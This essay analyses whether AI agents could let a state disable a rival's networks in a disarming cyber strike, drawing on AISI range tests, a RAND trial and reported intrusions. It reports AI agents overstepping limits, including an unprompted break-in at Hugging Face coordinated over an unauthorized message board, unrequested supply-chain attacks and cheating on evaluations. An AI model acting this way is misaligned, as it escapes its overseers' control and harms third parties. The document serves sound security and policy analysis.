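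Bahrami and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI agents attack a regional power grid. The agents switch protective relays out of phase at one substation, corrupt the load-balancing software at another, and disturb the frequency at a third. The operators cannot tell whether the cause is mechanical failure, bad weather or an attack, and new faults appear before they have dealt with the old ones. Damage to equipment would slow recovery further. In the 2007 Aurora test, Idaho National Laboratory showed that an attacker could destroy a 27-ton diesel generator by overriding its protective relays. Replacing the largest transformers takes between 18 months and three years. Agents might also spend weeks making small changes to backups, so that restoring a system from them would also restore the damage. Bahrami and colleagues call the grid attack theoretical and acknowledge that nobody has tested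 anything like it at scale.

The formula assumes that the attacker can keep causing faults after the victim has noticed. A country that cuts itself off from the internet, as Iran did in February 2026, gives up a great deal but makes the attacker's work much harder. Agents already inside its networks could keep operating, but the attacker could no longer see what they were doing or correct their mistakes.

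The attacker would also need to prepare without being detected. In the scenario for CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise for members of the US Congress in which an AI agent played Beijing, US intelligence detects Chinese preparations for a cyberattack during a 2027 crisis over Taiwan. A government with that much warning can disconnect some systems and put its forces on alert.

Even a successful attack of this kind might stop at level 3, simultaneous disruption. Bahrami and colleagues define a strategic cyber weapon as one whose effects last and are serious enough to influence a government's decisions, which is a lower standard than disarming it. They respond to the objection that cyberattacks cannot disarm an enemy by giving examples of erased data and of power grids held offline for weeks. They rightly compare these losses to bomb damage, but countries often keep fighting while being bombed.

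### Protecting the attacker

An attacker that left its own networks open could be hit by the same kind of strike. Danzig, who sits on RAND's board, put defense first when he discussed his 2025 RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and National Security: The Fierce Urgency of Now*, in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI automates both the defense of software and attacks on it, he said, and people disagree about which will dominate. Either way, he thinks the first state to gain these capabilities will have an advantage that is "significant but perishable". It can repair its own systems before others can attack them, and it can plant exploits in its opponents' software.

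Danzig wants the planted exploits to deter attacks. But a state with well-defended networks and footholds in everyone else's could also strike first, and its rivals would have no way of knowing which it intended.

Repairing a whole country's networks is an enormous job even with the best tools. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will find and exploit vulnerabilities before anyone can develop and install patches. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that organizations that deploy AI security tools in a hurry may create new vulnerabilities in the systems they are trying to protect.

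Repairing software can also weaken an attack. Rival countries use much of the same software, so a flaw in a common operating system exposes them both. If the leading state has the maker publish a fix, its rival can install it too, and the exploit becomes much less useful. If it keeps the flaw secret, its own hospitals and power companies remain vulnerable to anyone else who discovers it. It could distribute private fixes to its armed forces and a few essential companies, but each recipient makes a leak more likely. The chain therefore suits an attacker whose rival runs different equipment from its own or is much slower to patch.

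### What being first would be worth

Mitre and Predd use "wonder weapon" for a capability that emerges suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage, such as a splendid first cyber strike. Mitre told the Senate subcommittee that such an advantage could upset the military balance in key regions and accelerate technological competition. In the version of his testimony recorded for RAND, he also urged the government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon and to plan for China getting ahead. According to a summary of his June 2025 talk, no such tools existed at the time.

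In the same testimony, Mitre treats a slower change as a separate problem. AGI might shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it, for instance by making things easier to find than to hide. Mitre cites the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first.

Danzig's view is closer to this one. He expects AI to improve quickly at some things and slowly at others, and he doubts that AGI will suddenly arrive and overwhelm everything else. He argues that the advantage from a new model goes to whoever is quickest to use it for patching or attacking, and that fast followers, such as the makers of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, are not far behind. He thinks the United States is badly placed to move quickly, even if it has the best model. American AI companies' work is poorly integrated with national security, and Cyber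 Command borrows many of its civilian staff from the NSA for only two or three years.

In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, released in June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would bring a decisive economic and military advantage (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He expected AI to take over AI research and produce better and better systems, so that a small lead would grow into a large one before anyone could catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his conclusion that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" and his prediction that the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

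If he was right, the leader could take its time over all six steps while its rival fell further behind, and the rival's defenders would face tools they had never seen. But Aschenbrenner's prediction about nuclear deterrents covers hacking together with other advances, including billions of drones and much better missile defense, so it is not evidence that a cyberattack alone could disarm a nuclear power. Amadori and colleagues add that this school of thought depends on the winner keeping control of its superintelligence, which other experts think unlikely.

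Some specialists in war expect much less from being first. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by a scholar of international security, accepts that AGI would bring military advantages but argues that they are uncertain and easy to overstate. It argues that war is so competitive that armed forces already behave in ways that leave few easy victories, even for a perfect intelligence. OpenAI allows for both possibilities in its list of the features of AI most likely to affect international security, which includes capability thresholds that "flip deterrence dynamics" as well as the spread of technology, which erodes advantages.

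### How much of the work must stay with people?

A hypothetical example shows what the agents would have to achieve. Suppose a state wants to prepare attacks on 1,000 networks, and each network takes 2,000 hours of expert work, from reconnaissance to developing a reliable way to disable it. A team of 100 experts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need ten years to do those 2 million hours of work, and much of their first year's work would be useless by the end.

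If the state had 10,000 AI agents that were as good as the experts and worked at human speed but around the clock, each agent would have 200 hours of work, so the campaign would take a little over eight days.

Suppose instead that the agents can do only 90 percent of the work, and the 100 experts must do the other 10 percent. The experts' share is 200,000 hours, which would take them a year. The campaign would therefore take a year whether there were 10,000 agents or 10 million. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing, where the part of a job that can't be divided among processors sets a minimum time for the whole job.

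If h is the share of the work that stays with people, W the total hours and H the hours that the experts can work in a year, the human part takes T years:

$$T = \frac{hW}{H}$$

With the numbers above, T is simply 10h.

| Share left to people | Expert hours per target | Time for 100 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 10 years |
| 10% | 200 | 1 year |
| 1% | 20 | 5 working weeks |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2.5 working days |

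The experts limit how fast the campaign can go until their share of the work falls to about a quarter of 1 percent, or five hours per target. Below that, the limit is the eight days the agents need.

A bigger team would take less time. If all 1,870 staff of the NSA's GENIE program could do this work, they would finish the 10 percent share in about 107 hours each, or less than three weeks. Probably only some of them could have handled the hardest targets, but states that already have many skilled hackers would still get to a usable force sooner than others with the same AI.

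Nobody has published a good measure of how much of the work humans do in a real campaign. Anthropic estimated that Claude Code performed 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations by itself in the 2025 espionage campaign, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. In the example, that would leave the 100 experts with one to two years of work. But the estimate is the company's own, and it covers spying, not disabling systems. A share of operations is also different from a share of expert hours. Experts consulted by Breaking Defense said people still had to write the most advanced malware for the hardest targets, so the remaining work may be the slowest.

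The assumption that agents are as good as experts is also generous, especially against defenders who fight back. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests probably need to include such defenders, because agents have become too capable for the simpler settings used before.

A state might accept a year of preparation in peacetime, but some of the finished work would become useless during that year. Suppose that changes in the rival's networks ruin a tenth of the prepared targets every month, and that replacing one takes as much human work as preparing a new one. If humans still do 10 percent of the work, the 100 experts finish about 83 targets a month. They never reach 1,000, because at about 830 they lose as many each month as they add. If humans do only 1 percent, the experts could replace a month's losses from a full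 set of 1,000 in two and a half working days.

The argument for a disarming strike therefore depends on how much of the work humans still have to do. Better AI would reduce their share, but so would a commander who was willing to check less. Agents could then have all 1,000 attacks ready within days, but the commander would have to decide whether to start a war with a nuclear-armed rival based on work that no person had reviewed.

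## What have AI systems done against real and simulated networks?

There is now some public evidence on how much of this work AI agents can do without people. Since April 2026, government testers have watched agents take over entire simulated company networks, and spies and criminals have used agents against real networks since at least 2025. The test results are clearer because the testers know what access the agent started with and whether it succeeded, but most tests leave out the staff who would try to remove an intruder. Those staff are present in real intrusions, but outsiders usually have to rely on what a victim, an AI company or a security firm says happened.

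### AISI's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates frontier models, tests their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

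Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, which revealed little about how it would handle industrial equipment. A newer version solved both ranges in May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The last three rows of this table cover Zero Energy, a harder range whose results AISI published in December.

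| Reported | Model | Range | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
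| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to say much about the difference between three and six successes. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would succeed three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more about as often. The successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, since no model had solved it before.

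The Last Ones was also an easy target in some ways. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, and the network had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. This is evidence for level 1, better operations. Cooling Tower is partly relevant to level 3 because it involves industrial equipment, but beating one simulated plant is much less than completing Assante and Lee's second stage against a real one.

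### Zero Energy

By July, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had been building harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. An attacker wins by gaining administrative control of the research systems. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses. Unlike the earlier range, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

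Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardened cyber range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs is much stronger evidence than three in ten, since a model that succeeded only three-quarters of the time would have about a 3 percent chance of twelve successes in a row. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 1,000 runs would cost $168,000, which is trivial for a state.

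AISI gave the models a goal but didn't tell them how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

The test still favored the models in several ways. They ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no people or AI systems responded to intrusions. One Windows defense was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no passwords, but Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity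 simulation* that breaking into a network is different from starting inside one. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

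Zero Energy is the strongest public evidence for level 1. It is also relevant to level 2, broad access, because a state could afford to run such a model against thousands of networks. The test left out security teams, and how many footholds the state would gain and how long it would keep them depend on those teams.

### How fast the tests are falling

AISI also measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months for cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a later estimate, from February 2026, of 4.7 months. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

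$$g = 2^{12/d}$$

so the revision raised the yearly growth from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or about 4.3 times a year, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

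These estimates show the same direction of change, but AISI's tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and the best models succeed on the longest tasks nearly every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, and says that without this limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon.

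Cheating by models is another reason to treat test results with caution. In July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut may not have shown the skill the testers wanted to measure. The shortcut could still be useful in a real attack, unless it exists only in the test.

All these trends concern level 1. They measure single tasks of a few hours, so a faster doubling time does not show whether an agent could keep a foothold hidden for a year.

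Some tests use real software. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that in one such test the model found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database system and wrote a working exploit for it. In September 2026, OpenAI classed the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that can either produce zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI was judging its own product, though it had commercial reasons to avoid a label that restricts sales. The definition does not require a model to disable anything, so even a model that met both conditions would not have shown anything beyond levels 1 and 2.

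### RAND's trial and the agents that followed

AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomized trial measuring how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, as opposed to what it can do alone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, from novices to technically trained participants, attempted three complete attack chains. Half had help from AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half did not.

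Most of the differences between the two groups in completing a whole chain were small enough to be chance. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant either. Refusals also got in the way. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those had to follow up three or more times. With only 157 people spread over several skill levels and tasks, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

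It was also out of date within months. In a follow-up published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Human participants with a chatbot and up to eight hours had failed most of the harder ones. The researchers gave the agents simple instructions containing no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze.

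The improvement probably comes from both better models and the change from a chatbot that advises a person to an agent that does the work. The follow-up study cannot separate their effects. Nobody was defending its targets. One agent saved time by picking up where a different model had left off, which Sperisen and colleagues took as a sign that agents could exploit earlier break-ins that nobody had fully cleaned up.

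This is level 1 evidence, but it fits badly with the idea of one state's superiority, because anyone who could install Claude Code could have bought the same ability that month.

### Agents in real intrusions

The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was the first well-documented case of AI agents doing most of the work in a state's operation. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the roughly thirty targets. The human operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending the work was legitimate security testing. They stepped in at only four to six decision points in each intrusion.

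Anthropic said that a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that as many as four did. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical details that would let others verify its account. The campaign shows that a state-backed group could run many intrusions with little staff, which is level 1. The group gained access to only a few organizations, which is far short of level 2.

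A single unidentified attacker may have achieved more in Mexico. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the attacker had used Claude for about a month, beginning in December 2025, to break into Mexican government systems and steal 150 gigabytes of data. The data included documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records, voter records and employees' passwords. Gambit said the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorized access, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved.

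If Gambit is right, one person with a commercial AI product gained access to parts of a national government, which would once have taken a team. That is a step toward level 2 against a poorly defended opponent. But Gambit described theft, and nobody reported that the attacker had stopped tax collection or the water supply.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person having told them to. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

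The agents' cooperation matters more than the break-in to the argument about a disarming strike, because a state attacking a thousand networks would need agents that could divide up work and share what they learned. These agents did both without instructions. But 700 agents attacking one company is a much smaller operation than 700 agents each attacking a different one, so the intrusion is evidence for level 1.

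It also counts against level 3, simultaneous disruption. OpenAI took until July 20, a week after the attack ended, to work out that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a government's agents behaved like that in peacetime, they could reveal its preparations or start a conflict it did not want. AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later disclosed that, in tests run entirely in simulation, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks nobody had asked for more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

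### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI-driven intrusions had become common. Many used ARTEX, a set of AI agents that a Chinese security engineer published in July for authorized security testing. It uses outside models to turn a goal in plain language into commands. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against governments, banks, energy companies and others, and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

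Attackers have targeted many systems but compromised only a small share of them. In one campaign, which Microsoft attributed to a group aligned with the Chinese state, attackers compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. That figure counts attempts, although some reports, including Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, say the campaign opened the way into that many systems. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised systems, about 7 percent, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

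Reports disagree on how many organizations a second Chinese group, Vapor Panda, breached. iAfrica cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that the group targeted more than 200 organizations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites CrowdStrike, but says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The figures may come from different stages of the investigation or count different things. The difference matters because breaching 140 targets in 11 days would be remarkable, while nine out of more than 200 would be a low success rate.

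The backup-service campaign's 7 percent success rate is good enough for a thief, who can target anyone with something to steal. But a state preparing a disarming strike has to get into particular networks. At that rate, it would get into about 70 of 1,000 chosen networks. It would probably miss the best defended, since the FBI found that ARTEX is especially good at finding weaknesses in overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services. ARTEX also produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, although defenders have little time to react.

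This is stronger evidence for level 2 than the 2025 campaign, and it comes from real networks with real defenders. But criminals have the same tool. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organizations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. The most common models on attackers' machines were cheap Chinese ones, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. AISI placed open-weight models only months behind the best.

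Some victims lost services as well as data. On October 22, the European Commission detected an attack that its spokesman called AI-generated, and it took several applications offline as a precaution. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that disruption to the personnel and medical reimbursement systems lasted ten days. Staff could not enter leave or working hours but were still paid. The Commission told Infosecurity Magazine that the attackers had targeted individual systems (*European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*). It is unclear how much of the disruption came from the attackers and how much from the Commission's own precautions. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack left some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days. Both cases involved disruption at a single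 organization, which is below level 3.

### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

On June 11, 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's AI system Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* found that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim and that nobody had disclosed which systems were involved.

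The quotation spread after the *Economist* published it, often as news that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* rejects that version in its headline. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* describes the break-in as part of a controlled exercise. Virtual Uncle's skeptical blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* points out that the public has only Warner's account of a private conversation, and that his quotation does not include the word "test", which appeared in early viral posts. The post suggests that the model probably attacked replicas of the networks with permission, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody has confirmed it either.

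It is also unclear what "almost all" refers to. IBTimes UK paraphrases Warner as saying that the model had penetrated nearly every classified system it was tested on, which could mean hundreds of systems or a handful. Whether the model started inside the networks matters even more. Governments usually keep classified networks separate from the internet, and crossing that gap may be the hardest part of an attack. A model that testers had placed inside would have skipped it. Also, no one has said whether the networks' defenders were allowed to respond, or whether "broke into" meant full control or one unauthorized login.

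If Warner repeated the general's account accurately and the systems were real, Mythos could move through some of the best-protected networks in the world much faster than people can. That would be impressive at level 1 and would suggest that level 2 was within reach of an attacker who could first get inside. It would not show that Mythos could disable the systems it entered, and an exercise with the owner's permission is weak evidence of an ability to keep secret access to a rival's networks. The owner could also use the model's findings to repair the systems.

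### Many defended networks at once

No public test or incident has shown AI agents disabling many defended networks at once, keeping them down while their owners tried to restore them, and doing only the damage the attacker intended. AISI's ranges come closest to testing skill against strong defenses, but each run involved one small network, and the agents won by gaining control of it. They did not have to shut anything down or keep it down while defenders fought back.

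The closest real case may be a series of attacks that caused physical disruption across borders in the autumn of 2026. In at least eight European countries, attackers remotely changed the temperatures of supermarket refrigerators and made them overheat, according to Evans (2026), in *European Commission Targeted By AI Cyberattack*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Iran had used "a Chinese model" in the attacks on French supermarkets, but Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence and that Chinese state media denied the claim. Even if he was right, a supermarket refrigerator is easier to attack than a military network, and spoiled food does not stop a country from responding.

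Microsoft, large American banks and the NSA also had outages in November. LB.ua's *Politico* (2026) lists these alongside a hack that affected the websites of Air France, the BBC and Zoom. From outside, the beginning of a level 3 attack might look roughly like this, with several important organizations in trouble within days of one another. But large systems also fail without an attacker, and the list gives no common cause. The outages would be evidence of AI-enabled disruption only if investigators traced them to the same operation.

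Governments may have run larger trials in secret, so the gap in the public record does not prove that AI cannot do this. Even those trials would leave much uncertain, because the attackers would be practicing on copies of a rival's networks, built from whatever their spies had collected, against colleagues playing the defenders.

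## Why is disabling many networks at once harder than breaking in?

A state planning a disarming strike must not miss any network, because the one it misses may carry the order to retaliate. It must also keep its footholds secret until the day of the strike and then use them all within hours. AI would help with some of these difficulties much more than others.

### Speed, intensity and control

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) gives the fullest account of why attackers struggle to achieve speed, intensity and control at once. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to weaken this trade-off. Maschmeyer defines speed as the time from starting an operation to producing its effects. Intensity combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers the attacker's hold on the systems and on the effects of using them.

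Hackers have to trade off speed, scale and precision because they must work in secret, through machines that somebody else set up. Learning how those machines behave can take months, so hurrying leads to mistakes. Attacking more targets gives defenders more chances to notice. If, for illustration, defenders have a 0.1 percent chance of finding any given foothold in a month, an attacker with 1,000 footholds has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one that month, and defenders who find one may search for the rest. Precise effects take longer to prepare and usually mean attacking fewer systems.

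Maschmeyer tested the idea on Russian attacks in Ukraine. The hackers spent about 19 months preparing the 2015 power cut. They spent 31 months on the 2016 attack, which could in theory have done lasting damage but did not. They prepared NotPetya in about six months and it spread widely, but they could not control where it went. Its successor, BadRabbit, had limits on its spread and reached few targets. Stuxnet was precise and did physical damage, but took five years. Maschmeyer thinks an operation could be fast, intense and well controlled only if the hackers were "both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky".

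These cases are few, and most involve a single group. But the attacks should have been fairly easy for the attackers, who knew the language, had spies in Ukrainian institutions and often targeted systems that used Russian technology.

In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's low opinion of cyber operations ignored several key factors. The trade-off between speed, intensity and control also holds only if everything else stays equal. Attackers with much better tools might gain all three together, though they would then still have to give up some of one to get more of another. In his reply to Healey, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. That would count against an attempt to disarm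 a great power before it can respond, since few goals are more important or urgent.

He applied the argument to AI in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026). He argues that AI makes operations faster but not necessarily more effective, because models are good at recognizing patterns but poor at creativity and deception. His example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents took 17,600 actions in four days and the company quickly noticed them. People could supervise the agents more closely, but that would slow them down.

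The example is weaker than Maschmeyer suggests. Nobody had asked those agents to break into Hugging Face, let alone quietly, so their noise is weak evidence of how agents that a state had trained for stealth would behave. The models that later solved Zero Energy also seem more inventive than he allows, although they had no security team to deceive.

Maschmeyer does expect some attackers to try something like a disarming strike. If defensive AI can learn a group's methods from each operation, the group may put everything into one massive attack while its methods still work. He calls this "intensity-maxing" and thinks it would bring the greatest risk of losing control.

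### Fifty different systems

Even a patient attacker faces targets that differ from one another, because the owners of power stations, refineries and weapons bought their equipment at different times and adapted it to each site. Many divide their networks into segments with guarded links between them, or keep the most important parts off the internet. The attacker therefore has to gather intelligence on each target separately. Maschmeyer reports that after the Russian hackers found a flaw in the control software that Ukrainian power companies used, they took another 14 months to learn how to operate the equipment. Dragos, which studied the 2016 attack, thought its most damaging technique would be "very difficult to do at scale".

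AI agents could shorten this work if someone had stolen the sites' manuals and settings, but the sites would still differ, so the attack could fail separately at each one.

Those chances multiply. If an attack on each of n systems succeeds with probability p, and success against one has no bearing on success against another, the probability P that all of them succeed is

$$P = p^n$$

An attacker with a 95 percent chance of disabling each of 50 systems has only a 7.7 percent chance of disabling them all. At 99 percent per system the chance rises to 60.5 percent, and at 99.9 percent to 95.1 percent. For a 90 percent chance of disabling all 50, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8 percent against each. Testing could hardly establish that, because it would take about 1,500 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate is at least that high. The twelve successes in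 twelve runs on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate below 80 percent.

An attacker who can accept a few failures has much better odds. If each attack has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of disabling at least 45 of the 50 systems is 96 percent. Losing that many would be catastrophic for the victim and would probably count as level 3, simultaneous disruption. Whether it reached level 4, disruption without reprisal, would depend on what the remaining systems controlled.

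All this assumes that the 50 attacks are independent. Suppose instead that the systems rest on five shared platforms, such as an operating system or a tool for managing computers remotely, and that a successful attack on a platform disables the ten systems that use it. If each platform attack has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of disabling all 50 systems is 77.4 percent. An estimate less favorable to the attacker would also include a 99 percent chance that the attack works on each system, since two organizations rarely set up the same product in the same way.

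| What has to work | Chance that all 50 systems fail |
|---|---|
| 50 independent attacks at 95% each | 7.7% |
| 50 independent attacks at 99% each | 60.5% |
| 50 independent attacks at 99.9% each | 95.1% |
| 5 attacks on shared platforms at 95% each | 77.4% |
| 5 platforms at 95% each, then 50 systems at 99% each | 46.8% |

Shared platforms also make the attacker's failures larger. If each attack has a 95 percent chance of success, an attacker targeting 50 systems will miss 2.5 on average, whether it uses 50 separate attacks or five attacks on platforms shared by ten systems each. But when an attack on a shared platform fails, all ten systems keep running, so there is a 23 percent chance that at least ten survive. With 50 independent attacks, that chance is about 1 in 6,300.

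### Does everyone run the same software?

The argument about shared software is much older than AI agents. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. If most computers run the same system, they share its flaws, and one attack can work on all of them. This is usually called the monoculture argument, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

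eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after the report came out. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so that an exploit that worked on one machine might fail on the next. Geer felt vindicated, but he thought the underlying risk had not changed. Scrambling makes machines with the same flaw a little more independent, and agents that can adapt an exploit to each machine might undo some of that.

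The NotPetya attackers reached many networks through one shared supplier. They broke into the Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, a finance program that was popular in Ukraine and Russia, according to Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017). The company had neglected at least one of its servers for about four years. The attackers hid NotPetya in an update that customers received on June 22, 2017, and activated it on June 27. It then spread from each customer's machine across the network and made the data unrecoverable. The attackers left a ransom note offering to sell victims a key, but no key existed.

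Estimates of how many machines NotPetya hit differ widely. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that had encountered it, and found infections in 64 other countries. Later Microsoft data put the worldwide total below 20,000, with more than 70 percent in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. Maschmeyer gives 500,000 for Ukraine alone, but that is one anonymous expert's estimate, based on the large companies he had helped to recover. The true number may lie in between, because Microsoft's count probably misses machines that did not report to it, while the expert saw some of the worst cases. The economic damage, which Maschmeyer puts at about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's GDP for 2017, is better evidence of how widespread the attack was.

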